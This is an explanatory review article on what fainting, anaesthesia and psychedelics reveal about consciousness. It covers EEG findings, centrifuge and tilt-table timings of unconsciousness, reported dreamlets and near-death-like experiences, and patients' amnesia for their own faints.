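# Fainting, anaesthesia and psychedelics as evidence about consciousness and its loss

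## Why study consciousness through fainting, anaesthesia and psychedelics?

Fainting, general anaesthesia and psychedelic drugs each temporarily interrupt or change consciousness. Consciousness here means having any experience, such as seeing a room, feeling pain or dreaming. Fainting, or syncope, makes a person unresponsive within seconds. An anaesthetist removes responsiveness in measured steps by raising the dose of a drug, and restores it by stopping the drug. Psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin usually leave people awake but alter what they perceive, think and feel.

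Researchers study fainting, anaesthesia and psychedelics to learn what consciousness depends on, largely because all three alter it temporarily. Brain injury is the other large source of evidence, but an injured brain rarely returns to its earlier state. Kordas (2026) points out in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* that under an anaesthetic the same brain goes from waking to unresponsiveness and back without the structural damage that injury brings. Afterwards the person can often describe what, if anything, they experienced.

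Much of the evidence from the brain itself comes from electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up the summed voltage of many neurons, mostly in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Researchers sort the waves by frequency in hertz (Hz, cycles per second): delta below about 4 Hz, theta from 4 to 8, alpha from 8 to 13, beta from 13 to about 30, and gamma above that. The limits vary slightly between laboratories. Relaxed people with their eyes closed produce strong alpha waves at the back of the head. People in deep sleep produce large delta waves, which researchers long took as a sign of unconsciousness.

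EEG tracks changes in brain activity to the millisecond but detects little below the brain's surface. For example, ketamine, an anaesthetic that at lower doses makes people feel detached from their bodies, produces a rhythm of about 3 Hz in a deep part of the cortex. Researchers found this rhythm with electrodes inside the skull, but a routine EEG recording from the forehead misses it, as Chauhan and Khan (2026) explain in *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*.

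### Fainting

*2018 ESC Guidelines for the diagnosis and management of syncope* (Brignole, Moya and colleagues, 2018), the standard European guideline, defines syncope as a brief loss of consciousness caused by too little blood flow throughout the brain. It starts quickly and ends in complete recovery without treatment. If blood suddenly stops flowing to the brain, a person can lose consciousness within six to eight seconds. In the most common kind of syncope, pain, fear or standing for a long time triggers a reflex that lowers blood pressure and often slows the heart. Other faints are caused by a drop in blood pressure on standing up, or by heart disease.

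About 40% of adults faint at some point in their lives, according to *Cardiocerebral hemodynamic characteristics of vasovagal syncope associated with cerebral autoregulation impairment*. A faint usually lasts under a minute (van Dijk, van Rossum and Thijs, 2020, *Timing of Circulatory and Neurological Events in Syncope*). To study fainting, doctors strap a patient to a table that tilts upright, and record blood pressure, heartbeat, EEG and video until the patient faints. Military laboratories produce a related effect by spinning pilots in a centrifuge until acceleration drains blood from the head. In either case, researchers have only seconds to work with, which is too short for a scan or a series of questions.

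### Anaesthesia and sedation

General anaesthesia is a drug-induced state in which a patient can tolerate surgery. Bonhomme, Staquet and colleagues (2019), in *General Anesthesia*, describe the usual method as a combination of drugs meant to keep the patient still and unaware of the surroundings, prevent memory of the operation, and limit the body's stress response to injury. Sedation is the milder end of the same scale. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Continuum of Depth of Sedation* (1999) grades depth by the stimulus needed to get a response. Under minimal sedation, a patient responds normally to speech. Under moderate sedation, the patient still responds purposefully to speech or a touch, and under deep sedation, only to repeated or painful stimulation. Under general anaesthesia, even painful stimulation does not rouse the patient.

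The drugs produce these states in different ways. Propofol, given into a vein, and inhaled anaesthetics such as sevoflurane and isoflurane act largely by strengthening inhibition between neurons, and they make brain activity more stereotyped and less well coordinated between regions. Dexmedetomidine, a sedative, acts through the brain's own sleep pathways. The EEG of a patient given it looks much like that of non-REM sleep, the stages without rapid eye movements, and a lightly sedated patient remains easy to rouse. Ketamine blocks the NMDA receptor, one of the receptors through which neurons excite each other, and leaves the cortex highly active. Chauhan and Khan give rough dose ranges for ketamine: 0.1 to 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for pain relief, 0.5 to 1 for marked detachment from body and surroundings, and 1 to 2 for unresponsiveness. They warn that the ranges overlap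 and that people differ.

A single dose of propofol wears off in minutes, but an anaesthetist can keep a patient or volunteer at a chosen level of anaesthesia for hours and then let the drug clear. This gives researchers time to use almost every instrument in neuroscience. They can measure the concentration of the drug, give commands at intervals, record EEG and scan the brain. They can also stop the drug, or rouse the volunteer, and immediately ask about the last few minutes.

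### Classic psychedelics

The classic psychedelics are LSD, psilocybin (from certain mushrooms), mescaline and DMT. They produce their effects mainly by activating a serotonin receptor called 2A. Psilocybin taken by mouth acts for roughly four to six hours and LSD for eight to twelve, while injected or smoked DMT lasts well under an hour. People report moving patterns, intensified colours and emotions, and a changed sense of time. At higher doses they also report ego dissolution, a weakening or loss of the sense of being a self separate from the world. The acute effects wear off, though some people describe lasting changes in mood or outlook.

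Psychedelics have a large advantage over fainting as a source of evidence, because most people on them can still talk. Researchers can question them during the experience as well as afterwards, and compare their answers with EEG or scans taken at the time. But people on psychedelics remain conscious throughout, so the drugs offer evidence about how consciousness varies and little about what it takes to have it at all. Ketamine is used as an anaesthetic and is chemically unrelated to LSD, but according to Chauhan and Khan, the brain-wide pattern of activity it produces resembles psychedelic states more than it resembles propofol anaesthesia.

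### How far these are natural experiments

In a natural experiment, an event the researcher didn't arrange, such as an accident, an illness or a new law, changes one condition and leaves the others roughly the same, so a comparison can reveal a cause. A standard example is John Snow's study of cholera in London in the 1850s. Two companies supplied water to the same streets, and one took its water from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage. Snow compared the deaths among their customers.

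An ordinary faint comes closest to this because nobody arranges it, but that also means nobody is usually recording. *Sub-Scalp Implantable Telemetric EEG (SITE)* notes that portable EEG worn for a short period very rarely catches a faint. The good recordings therefore come from faints that doctors provoke. Surgical anaesthesia is also deliberate, but surgeons and patients want it for reasons unrelated to research, so researchers observe what would have happened anyway. BPS Research Digest's *Inverse zombies studied using anaesthesia* (2011) lists the drawbacks: patients with various illnesses, mixtures of drugs and messy conditions.

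Experiments on volunteers can avoid some complications. In one of the two experiments in *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers randomly assigned 39 healthy men to propofol or dexmedetomidine and raised the dose until the men stopped responding. However, *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* acknowledges that unresponsiveness in such experiments corresponds to moderate sedation and is not comparable with surgical anaesthesia.

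A more serious problem is that none of these episodes changes only one factor. A faint reduces blood flow to the whole brain, and the cortex fails before the brainstem, which withstands a lack of blood better. Stress hormones shift at the same time. Ketamine acts on several targets besides the NMDA receptor. Xenon, an anaesthetic gas, also blocks that receptor, yet it slows the EEG while ketamine adds fast activity, so the shared target cannot explain either drug's effect on the brain. Even the effect of dose is hard to isolate, because researchers have mostly studied high doses of ketamine as quick injections and low doses as slow infusions, and Chauhan and Khan caution that the speed of delivery alone can change the EEG. In psychedelic studies, participants nearly always know whether they have had the drug or a placebo, so their expectations change as well as their brain chemistry.

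A brain change that accompanies unresponsiveness under one drug may be a side effect of that drug. If the same change also occurs under drugs that work differently, or during a faint, it is more likely to be connected with consciousness. This is the main reason for comparing these episodes.

### Five things the word "conscious" runs together

The philosopher Ned Block, in *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, calls consciousness a "mongrel concept", a single word for several things. In everyday speech, a person who has "lost consciousness" does not react, does not notice the surroundings, has no experience, and has nothing to remember or report later. Anaesthesia researchers have had to distinguish these. A framework by Robert Sanders and colleagues, which *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness* adopts for patients with brain injuries, separates responsiveness, connectedness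 and consciousness. Kordas adds memory and report.

To respond to a command, a person must hear it, be alert enough to understand it, choose an action, and have muscles that can carry it out. Someone who does not react to speech or touch is *unresponsive*, whether or not they are experiencing anything.

A person has *connected consciousness* when events in their surroundings enter into their experience. Someone who is dreaming, unaware of the bedroom, has *disconnected consciousness*.

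*Having any experience* is the broadest of the five. Only a person with no experience at all is unconscious in the strict sense.

*Remembering* requires the brain to form a memory, keep it and retrieve it later. A failure at any of those steps is amnesia, which can leave a person unable to remember an experience they had.

*Reporting* depends on all the steps of memory. It also depends on whether the person can find words and is willing to speak, and on when somebody asks. A retrospective report is an account that a person gives after the experience has ended.

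| Case | Responds? | Connected? | Any experience? | Remembers? | Reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep general anaesthesia | No | Presumably not | Presumably not | No | Nothing to tell |
| A dream during sleep | No | Mostly not | Yes | Sometimes | Only after waking |
| A sedated patient who answers, then forgets | Yes | Yes | Yes, on any ordinary view | No | At the time, not later |
| A psychedelic trip at a moderate dose | Yes | Yes, in altered form | Yes | Mostly | Yes, though words may fail |

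The first row includes the word "presumably" because both behaviour and reports can mislead. For this reason, Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022), in *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?*, object to labelling deep anaesthesia and slow-wave sleep "unconscious". They also note that people woken from supposedly blank states sometimes describe experiences. Kordas points out an asymmetry in the evidence. A patient who follows a command has understood it, and a patient who recalls the surgeon's conversation took it in. But a patient who does neither may have been unconscious, disconnected or paralysed, or may have forgotten. Some patients under general anaesthesia can squeeze a hand on request if the anaesthetist keeps the paralysing drug out of one arm.

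Medical definitions tend to gloss over this, for good practical reasons. The American Society of Anesthesiologists defines its levels, from minimal sedation to general anaesthesia, largely by responsiveness. Brignole and colleagues describe transient loss of consciousness as "real or apparent", and ask doctors to recognise it by its short duration, abnormal control of movement, loss of responsiveness and amnesia for the episode. A doctor needs signs that a patient or a bystander can describe. The same list is awkward for a researcher, because a person who had a vivid experience during a faint and then forgot it would meet every criterion.

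The guideline also describes cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle tone in which people fall limp and cannot respond but remember the attack afterwards. A bystander might well mistake it for a faint. Bonhomme and colleagues list purposeful response to command as a feature of connected consciousness, but this holds only when the person can move some muscle.

### The inverse zombie

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one but has no experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* explains that few people believe zombies exist. They matter because of the argument that if they are possible, the physical facts do not determine the facts about experience, and physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.

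Mashour and LaRock (2008), in *Inverse zombies, anesthesia awareness, and the hard problem of unconsciousness*, reversed the idea with the inverse zombie, which is conscious but appears unconscious because it does not speak, move or react to injury. They argue that surgery sometimes produces something very close to this. A breathing tube stops the patient from speaking, a muscle relaxant stops all movement, and opioids dampen the body's reactions to pain. If the anaesthetic fails to remove awareness, an observer may see no sign that the patient is aware. Mashour and LaRock took the rate of awareness with later recall to be about 0.15%, in line with studies of the time. With 30 million general anaesthetics a year in the United States, that came to 45,000 patients.

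They also argued that these patients are evidence against behaviourism, which holds that to be in pain is to behave in certain ways, because the patients are in pain but do not behave at all. This works against a crude behaviourism, but a more careful behaviourist would define pain by what the patient is disposed to do, and could reply that this patient would scream if the muscle relaxant wore off. The parallel with the original philosophical zombie is also loose. That zombie matches a conscious person atom for atom, whereas an aware patient matches an unconscious one only in outward behaviour. The two patients' brains presumably differ, so the inverse zombie does not threaten physicalism, and a good enough instrument could in principle identify the aware patient.

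Mashour and LaRock call the search for that instrument the "hard problem of unconsciousness" and regard it as a practical problem. The monitors in operating theatres at the time, which reduce the EEG to a single number, responded poorly to ketamine, xenon and nitrous oxide, and could react to drugs that have no effect on consciousness. Later candidates measure the complexity of the brain's activity or of its response to a magnetic pulse. Researchers have to calibrate any such instrument on people whose state they already know, and for that they depend largely on what those people say. The estimate of 45,000 patients therefore includes only those who would remember. Decades earlier, Ludwig Wittgenstein noted in *Zettel* that most people say one feels nothing under an anaesthetic, but some say one might feel and then forget it completely.

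## What happens in the seconds before, during and after a faint?

A faint begins with a fall in blood pressure. When someone stands still for a long time, blood pools in the veins of the legs and abdomen, so less returns to the heart and the heart pumps less with each beat. Pressure may drift down for several minutes. In many people the heart then slows or briefly stops, usually in the last minute before the faint, and the pressure collapses.

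As blood pressure falls, the brain's blood vessels at first widen, which keeps blood flow roughly constant until pressure drops below about 60 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). This adjustment takes 2 to 10 seconds, which is too slow if the heart stops suddenly. According to van Dijk and colleagues, pressure can then halve within three seconds of the last beat. People typically notice nothing for the first three or four seconds and lose consciousness after about eight, so anyone who does feel something wrong has only a few seconds to lie down.

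In the seconds before a faint, sight dims, narrows and then disappears. According to *Symptoms and signs of syncope* (Wieling, Thijs and colleagues, 2009), hearing may fail next, and the eyes turn upwards as the person loses consciousness. Their expression becomes vacant or their head and jaw drop, and then they fall. Their arms may jerk. Lying flat brings blood back to the brain, and the person usually comes round within seconds.

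### Why sight fails first

The fluid inside the eye is normally at a pressure of 10 to 20 mm Hg, which blood must overcome to enter the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The pressure inside the skull is usually lower, so as blood pressure falls, blood stops flowing through the retina while it can still flow through the brain. In centrifuge experiments, vision blacks out when the peak blood pressure at eye level drops below about 20 mm Hg. The outer parts of the retina lie at the far ends of its arteries, where pressure is lowest, so the edges of the visual field usually disappear first, causing tunnel vision.

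An experiment cited in *The +Gz-induced loss of consciousness curve* (Whinnery and Forster, 2013) supports the explanation. Researchers pressed on the eyes of ten healthy people hard enough to stop blood from entering the eyes. The subjects' vision blacked out after an average of 9.4 seconds, although nothing had reduced the blood supply to their brains. Pilots use "blackout" to mean this loss of sight in someone who is still conscious and can hear and think. In everyday English, "blacking out" means fainting, so a person who says that everything went black may be describing either.

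Some people lose the ability to act before they lose their sight. This can happen in people whose damaged nerves can no longer tighten their blood vessels when they stand, so their blood pressure sinks slowly to a low but steady level. Van Dijk and colleagues describe such patients freezing where they stand or sit. They are conscious but can't carry out a decision as simple as sitting down, and may stay like this until somebody pulls them onto a chair. If their blood pressure falls further, they may lose their sight and then consciousness. In a fast faint, the same inability to act lasts only a few seconds.

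### How long the brain works without blood

The most direct measurement comes from an experiment that an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve today. During the Second World War, pilots were losing consciousness as they climbed steeply after bombing runs. Ralph Rossen, Herman Kabat and John Anderson suspected that too little blood was reaching the brain. To test this, they built an inflatable neck cuff that cut off the brain's blood supply for up to 100 seconds, and in 1943 they published the results as *Acute arrest of cerebral circulation in man*. The subjects first lost consciousness. Then their pupils dilated, their bodies stiffened and jerked, and they lost control of their bladders and eventually their bowels.

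The subjects were prisoners and patients with schizophrenia, who depended on the institutions that held them and could not easily refuse. The experiment exposed them to a risk of brain injury with no medical benefit to them. Researchers still cite the timings because nobody has repeated the experiment in this form. Whinnery and Forster give the average time to unconsciousness as 6.4 to 6.9 seconds in 74 people.

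Whinnery and Forster's own figures come from acceleration-induced loss of consciousness, or G-LOC. Researchers measure this acceleration in G, where 1 G is the normal pull of gravity. The figures cover 888 episodes in two American military centrifuges between 1978 and 1992, in about 723 healthy people, mostly fighter pilots. At least two investigators watched the videotape of each episode and timed the moment when the person's muscles suddenly relaxed, their eyes fixed in a stare, or they stopped responding. The timings had to agree to within a second.

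When the force rose by 1 G per second or more, people lost consciousness after an average of 9.1 seconds. Raising it faster did not shorten this time, and neither did forces above 7 G. Nobody lost consciousness in under five seconds. The likely reason is that once blood has stopped reaching the brain, a stronger force can't reduce the flow further. The remaining time depends on how long the brain can work on the oxygen and fuel it already has. An influential curve from 1956, based on only 14 cases of unconsciousness, had put the time at two to two and a half seconds under the most abrupt acceleration.

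| Cause | Timing starts when | Average time to unconsciousness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck cuff | The cuff cuts off the blood supply | 6.4–6.9 seconds | 74 people |
| Police neck restraint | An officer applies the restraint | 7.9 seconds | 24 police volunteers |
| The heart stops | The last heartbeat | About 8 seconds | Estimate from a review |
| Rapid acceleration | The force begins to rise | 9.1 seconds | 391 episodes |
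| Gradual acceleration | The force begins to rise | 74 seconds | 298 episodes |
| Tilt-table faint | The table tilts | Often many minutes | Varies with the patient and the test |

The first four times differ partly because the timing starts at different points. A cuff stops blood flow almost at once. After the last heartbeat, pressure left in the arteries keeps some blood moving for a few seconds, and a centrifuge takes time to build up force. The brain's reserve is therefore probably nearer to the six or seven seconds of the cuff experiment. With gradual acceleration, most of the 74 seconds passes before the force becomes more than the person can withstand.

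Tilt tests have no comparable standard time. Doctors tilt the patient head-up to between 60 and 80 degrees, typically for up to 35 minutes. If the patient doesn't faint, they may give nitroglycerin, which widens the blood vessels. In a study of 35 tilt-induced faints in which the heart paused, a third of the pauses began after the patient had lost consciousness or less than three seconds before. Those pauses came too late to cause the faints, so the fall in blood pressure must already have been enough. Faints outside the laboratory may be more abrupt. Sutton, Fedorowski and colleagues note in *Tilt testing remains a valuable asset* (2021) that slowing and pauses of the heart are more prominent in spontaneous faints than in tilt-induced ones.

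### The cortex fails before the brainstem

In *The semiology of tilt-induced reflex syncope in relation to electroencephalographic changes*, Van Dijk, Thijs and colleagues (2014) compared EEG and video, second by second, from 69 faints recorded during tilt tests. In some patients the EEG slowed and then returned to normal, while in others it slowed, went flat, slowed again and then recovered. The patients whose EEG went flat had lower blood pressure and longer gaps between heartbeats, and they were unconscious for longer.

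The researchers then sorted the visible signs by the EEG phase in which they appeared:

- Loss of consciousness, opening of the eyes and general stiffening began in the first slow phase. They continued while the EEG was flat and ended in the second slow phase.
- Jerks occurred while the EEG was slow and stopped when it went flat.
- Moaning or other sounds, roving eyes and noisy, laboured breathing occurred only while the EEG was flat.
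- Snoring and a dropped jaw could occur in either phase.

Since the jerks stopped when the EEG went flat, they probably depend on a cortex that is still partly working. The sounds and roving eye movements probably come from the brainstem, which controls breathing and basic eye movements and normally works under the influence of higher regions. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that the cortex and, later, the brainstem go through the same two steps. Each first loses some functions and produces abnormal activity, because inhibition has failed, and then falls silent. They infer the brainstem's steps from behaviour, since scalp EEG doesn't record its activity.

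In these results, patients whose EEG went flat were not significantly more likely to jerk their arms than those whose EEG only slowed. Jerking therefore does not reliably indicate an especially severe faint, although doctors sometimes use the term "convulsive syncope" as if it did.

### Recovery and confusion

*The +Gz recovery of consciousness curve* (Whinnery, Forster and Rogers, 2014) analysed the 760 centrifuge episodes that had complete records of both loss and recovery. People remained unconscious for an average of 10.4 seconds, with a range from 1 to 38. They recovered sooner when the centrifuge slowed down faster, taking an average of 8.3 seconds when the force fell by at least 1 G per second and 13.6 seconds when it fell by less than 0.5 G per second. The peak force mattered much less, probably because operators stopped every run as soon as they saw the person lose consciousness.

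So even with rapid slowing, the brain needed several seconds of restored blood flow before it worked normally. Whinnery and colleagues compare this delay with the time people take to lose consciousness and suggest that a similar mechanism may underlie both. They give the time to lose consciousness as 10.4 seconds, apparently by mistake, because the earlier paper reported 9.1. Using 9.1 seconds brings the two times closer together, but similar averages are weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

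People who come round cannot act straight away. In an earlier review of 501 episodes from the same research programme, *Acceleration Induced Loss of Consciousness*, Whinnery and Whinnery (1988) described a test of this delay. A warning light and a tone came on as soon as a person lost consciousness, and the person had to switch them off on recovering. On average, people were unconscious for 11.9 seconds, then confused and disoriented for another 16 seconds before they could respond. In about 70% of the episodes they jerked for around four seconds. The jerks began after about eight seconds of unconsciousness, once blood had started to return to the brain, and ended as the person came round. This timing fits the tilt-table finding that jerks need a partly working cortex.

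An ordinary faint seems to leave less confusion. According to lecture notes from the International League Against Epilepsy (ILAE, 2015), consciousness usually returns within a few seconds of lying down, and any confusion or drowsiness does not last long. This may be partly because a person who faints falls flat, whereas a harness holds the pilot upright until the centrifuge slows. The measurements also differ. A fainter who opens their eyes and answers a question may seem fully recovered, but nobody has timed how long they would take to switch off an alarm.

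### Is lack of blood the whole cause?

The centrifuge and the neck cuff show that cutting off the brain's blood supply is enough to cause unconsciousness. In an ordinary faint, however, nerves linking the heart and brain are also active, and they may do more than lower blood pressure. Lovelace, Ma and colleagues tested this in mice (*Vagal sensory neurons mediate the Bezold–Jarisch reflex and induce syncope*, 2023). They identified a group of sensory neurons in the vagus nerve that run mainly from the walls of the heart's lower chambers to an area of the brainstem. They genetically altered these neurons to respond to light, then stimulated them through an optical fibre.

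Within seconds, the mice fell over and lay still. Their hearts stopped for an average of 4.7 seconds, their blood pressure and breathing rate dropped, and their pupils widened. About six to eight seconds after the light came on, their EEG power fell by half and their eyes rolled. Electrodes deep in the brain showed that most neurons had fallen silent, a larger drop in activity than the animals' lack of movement could explain. When the researchers destroyed the sensory neurons, the light no longer made the mice faint.

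Two findings led Lovelace and colleagues to suggest that a brain circuit contributes directly to fainting. First, they gave the mice atropine, a drug that blocks the nerve signals that slow the heart. Their hearts no longer stopped, but the mice still fainted, though later. Second, they changed the activity of a region deep in the brain called the periventricular zone. Suppressing it made the faints last longer. Activating it made the mice more alert, and two of the five did not faint.

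Blood flow to the brain still fell under atropine, though more slowly and less steeply, and that fall alone could have caused the faints. The second finding is more persuasive because neither suppressing nor activating the region changed how far the animals' heart rate and breathing slowed. But the researchers did not report measuring blood flow to the brain in those experiments, so it may still have differed. The group of five mice was also small.

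It is also unclear what activates these neurons in a natural faint. Gert van Dijk, the neurologist who led the tilt-table study, told Nature (2023) that the question was "one of the biggest riddles of my entire career". A long-standing idea is that the neurons respond when the heart contracts forcefully while nearly empty, but earlier studies found evidence against it.

### What the order of failure says about experience

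All these timings depend on what an observer can see. Whinnery and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the interval they measured "absolute incapacitation" instead of unconsciousness. The centrifuge figures record when people became unresponsive and when they began to respond again. Experience may have stopped at the same moment as responsiveness, a little earlier or a little later.

The order in which functions fail shows that consciousness can continue without sight or the ability to act. A pilot can still be conscious after losing sight, and so can patients who freeze when their blood pressure is low. Patients also become unresponsive while their EEG is slow but not flat, so fainting does not require a flat EEG.

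The brainstem can keep a person breathing and moving their eyes while the EEG is flat. This supports the common view that experience depends on the cortex, and ends when the cortex fails, only if people experience nothing during the flat phase. The main evidence for that is that they remember nothing of it. A flat trace from the scalp also doesn't prove that every part of the cortex is inactive.

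The slow phase is harder still to interpret. The cortex is active enough to produce jerks and mumbling, so it might also support some experience. Charpier (2023), in *Between life and death*, considers it unclear when consciousness is lost relative to the EEG changes. He also describes experiments in which the cortex of rats deprived of oxygen showed a burst of fast activity before falling silent, so brain activity does not always fade steadily as oxygen runs out. No one knows whether the rats experienced anything during the burst.

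Van Dijk and colleagues note that when the heart stops suddenly, some people realise that something was wrong only after they come round. Their experience may have ended too quickly for them to notice, or they may have felt themselves losing consciousness but formed no memory of it. The video and the EEG would look the same in either case.

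## What do people experience during a faint, and when does it occur?

Doctors seldom ask people what they experienced during a faint, so most of the evidence comes from volunteers who fainted on purpose and from pilots in centrifuges. Many describe dreams or visions. Others remember nothing, and some do not believe they lost consciousness.

### Hallucinations in fainting volunteers

For *Syncope* (1994), Lempert, Bauer and Schmidt had 59 healthy students make themselves faint. The students squatted and breathed hard for 20 seconds, stood up quickly, then strained for 10 seconds as if breathing out against a closed throat. They fell onto a foam mat while two cameras filmed them. An assistant kept telling them to count aloud, which showed when they stopped responding and when they started again. The researchers interviewed them as soon as they came round.

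Forty-two students fainted completely, meaning they became unresponsive and could not remember falling. They took an average of 12.1 seconds to speak again. Sixty percent reported hallucinations, which were always at least partly visual. Some saw only a grey haze, coloured patches or bright lights, while others saw realistic scenes, usually with familiar people or places. The 36% who reported sounds heard anything from rushing and roaring to screams and voices, but never words they could make out. Four felt they had left their bodies. Students commonly described weightlessness, detachment and peace, and only 17% found the faint unpleasant.

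Another 13 students fell but stayed at least partly conscious. They remembered falling, felt dazed and could not control their movements. These episodes lasted an average of 4.4 seconds and usually involved no hallucinations. One student stayed on his feet but stumbled about with a fixed stare, could not count for ten seconds, and later remembered none of it. Nearly half of those who fainted completely raised their heads, sat up or stood while still unresponsive. An onlooker could have learned little from the students' movements about what they were experiencing.

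### Dreamlets in the centrifuge

*Psychophysiologic Correlates of Unconsciousness and Near-Death Experiences* (Whinnery, 1997) reviewed nearly 1,000 episodes of G-force-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC), collected over 16 years from centrifuges and fighter aircraft. After each centrifuge episode, researchers interviewed the person on videotape and then gave them a questionnaire. They interviewed many of these people again over the following months.

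In 35 to 40% of episodes, people described what Whinnery calls dreamlets, which they could tell from ordinary dreams only because they were shorter. Dreamlets were vivid and often pleasant, and they frequently included family, friends and beautiful places. A 20-year-old man dreamed he was outdoors at home in Michigan with his mother and brother, and was pleased to have got there without taking leave. Another man dreamed he was floating on his back in a blue ocean, and did not want to wake up.

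A third man felt himself gliding down the aisle of a grocery store as if on a magic carpet. He wanted a carton of ice cream but could not move his arm to reach it. Meanwhile, he could hear the centrifuge's warning horn but could not move to switch it off. His experience was therefore partly connected to his surroundings, although he would have looked unresponsive to anyone watching.

People were more likely to report a dreamlet the longer they had been unresponsive. Out-of-body experiences were uncommon and tended to follow long or repeated episodes. One man, walking down a hallway after several episodes, felt for about three minutes that he was also above and behind himself, watching his body walk. He was awake at the time, so this experience, at least, did not occur while he was unconscious.

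### Near-death-like experiences and the EEG

Lempert and colleagues noticed that the students' hallucinations resembled near-death experiences, in which people who come close to dying describe peace, bright light or leaving the body. Thirty years later, Martial, Piarulli and colleagues measured this resemblance while recording brain activity (*EEG signature of near-death-like experiences during syncope-induced periods of unresponsiveness*, 2024). They used much the same method to make 27 volunteers faint, each wearing 256 electrodes, and got usable recordings from 22. The faints lasted 22 seconds on average.

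After the volunteers had come round and described what they remembered, the researchers gave them the Greyson scale, a standard 16-item questionnaire about near-death experiences. Each item is scored from 0 to 2, and researchers count a total of 7 or more out of 32 as a near-death experience. Because the volunteers were in no danger, Martial and colleagues call experiences that reach this threshold "near-death-like". Eight of the 22 volunteers reached it, with scores from 7 to 14.

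| Feature reported | Scored 7 or more (8 people) | Scored below 7 (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time sped up or slowed down | 8 | 12 |
| Separation from the body | 8 | 8 |
| Peace or pleasantness | 7 | 8 |
| Faster thoughts | 7 | 3 |
| More vivid senses | 6 | 5 |
| Harmony or unity with the universe | 5 | 3 |
| Joy | 4 | 2 |
| Scenes from the past | 4 | 0 |
| Entering another, unearthly world | 4 | 0 |
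| Brilliant light | 2 | 0 |
| A mystical being, presence or unidentifiable voice | 2 | 0 |

Nobody answered yes to the other five questions, which were about suddenly understanding everything, sensing events elsewhere, seeing the future, seeing dead or religious spirits, and reaching a point of no return.

During the faint, the volunteers' EEGs showed more delta and theta activity than at rest. The eight high scorers had more of this slow activity than the other 14, along with more fast beta activity, mainly in the temporal and frontal lobes. So the richest reports came from people with more of the slow waves that researchers long took as a sign of unconsciousness. Across all 22 volunteers, higher scores went with more delta and theta activity in several areas, including the right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain that helps produce the sense of where one's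 body is. The high scorers' signals were also more complex, meaning harder to compress, over large parts of the parietal cortex, and their activity in different regions was more closely coordinated in the delta, theta and fast beta bands.

Martial and colleagues consider these patterns promising markers of disconnected consciousness. But most of the 14 low scorers also had a distorted sense of time, and more than half felt separate from their bodies. The study compared richer experiences with sparser ones, so it cannot show how brain activity differs between people who dream during a faint and people who experience nothing.

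Movement is another difficulty. People who faint fall, jerk and moan, and the electrical signals from their muscles can obscure brain activity in the EEG. The researchers removed contaminated stretches and kept on average more than 70% of each recording. In the uncleaned recordings, the two groups did not differ significantly. Martial and colleagues argue from this that movement did not create the difference, because the uncleaned recordings contain more signal from movement. This is reasonable, but it means the finding depends on how they cleaned the data. They found largely the same differences when they compared only volunteers who jerked, or only those who made sounds.

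Seven of the eight high scorers made sounds during the faint, compared with four of the other 14. In the tilt-table study by van Dijk and colleagues, patients moaned only while their EEG was flat, which happened in deeper faints. The high scorers may have fainted more deeply, which could have affected both their EEG and their reports. The researchers monitored the volunteers' hearts for safety but did not save the recordings, so they could not compare how severe the faints were.

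The scores also come from a single interview. In Nautilus' *The New Science of the Near-Death Experience* (2026), Martial describes a later hospital study, unpublished at the time, in which patients' accounts of near-death experiences gained some features and lost others. A patient might mention no out-of-body experience on waking but report one two months later. Interviewing people immediately avoids some of these changes, but they may still be confused, and a direct question about leaving the body may prompt an answer they would not have volunteered.

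### Faints that people do not notice

About half of the people in Whinnery's review did not at first realise they had been unconscious, and many were shocked to see themselves on videotape. Some felt an urge to hide the episode and kept quiet, hoping someone would tell them what had happened. Many confabulated, meaning they filled the gap with an invented account without intending to deceive.

Whinnery divides the episodes into four types:

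1. The person has no idea that they lost consciousness.
2. The person knows that something unusual happened but not what it was.
3. The person knows that they lost consciousness but cannot describe a dreamlet.
4. The person knows that they lost consciousness and can describe a dreamlet.

The briefest episodes are usually of the first type, and people are more likely to recognise what happened after longer episodes. The types classify what people can report, so the third type includes both people who had no dreamlet and people who forgot one.

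Pilots also had a motive to keep quiet, because regulations used to restrict them from flying after any change in consciousness, so it is hard to know how many were really unaware that they had lost consciousness. At least some were, including a naval aviator who wrote to Whinnery that he had lost consciousness in flight at least three times and had realised it only after reading Whinnery's work.

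Hospital patients, who have less reason to hide a faint, also fail to notice when they faint. *Amnesia for loss of consciousness is common in vasovagal syncope* (O'Dwyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2011) reports on 159 patients who fainted on a tilt table in Dublin. A doctor and a nurse had to agree that the patient had lost consciousness. Once the patient was alert and their blood pressure and heart rate had recovered, the staff asked, "What happened to you?" and then, "Did you blackout?", and repeated both questions 15 minutes later. They had not told patients to expect the questions, and they did not count anyone who was unsure as denying the faint.

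| When asked | Under 60 (105 patients) | 60 or over (54 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| On recovery | 25 denied it (24%) | 27 denied it (50%) |
| 15 minutes later | 21 denied it (20%) | 23 denied it (43%) |

After 15 minutes, 44 patients (28%) still denied the faint. Older patients did so about twice as often as younger ones, but age no longer predicted denial once O'Dwyer and colleagues accounted for other factors. Patients were more likely to deny the faint if their hearts slowed less or if they recalled no warning signs before earlier faints. Blood pressure fell about as much in patients who denied the faint as in those who did not. Among patients over 60, the two groups also scored about the same on a short test of memory and thinking, although this test misses subtle problems. O'Dwyer and colleagues suggest that too little blood reaches brain areas needed for memory, or that stress hormones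 play a part, but they measured neither.

They call the denial amnesia, but a patient who experienced nothing during the faint had no experience to forget. Such a patient can only infer the gap from what came before and after it, such as fading sight and then finding themselves lying flat. If they also forget the last few seconds before the faint, they may notice no break. A denial is therefore weak evidence about whether they experienced anything during the faint. Denials do matter for treatment, because a patient who is unaware of fainting may tell the doctor that they tripped. Among those who denied the faint, 34% had previously broken a bone in a faint or unexplained fall, compared with 17% of the others.

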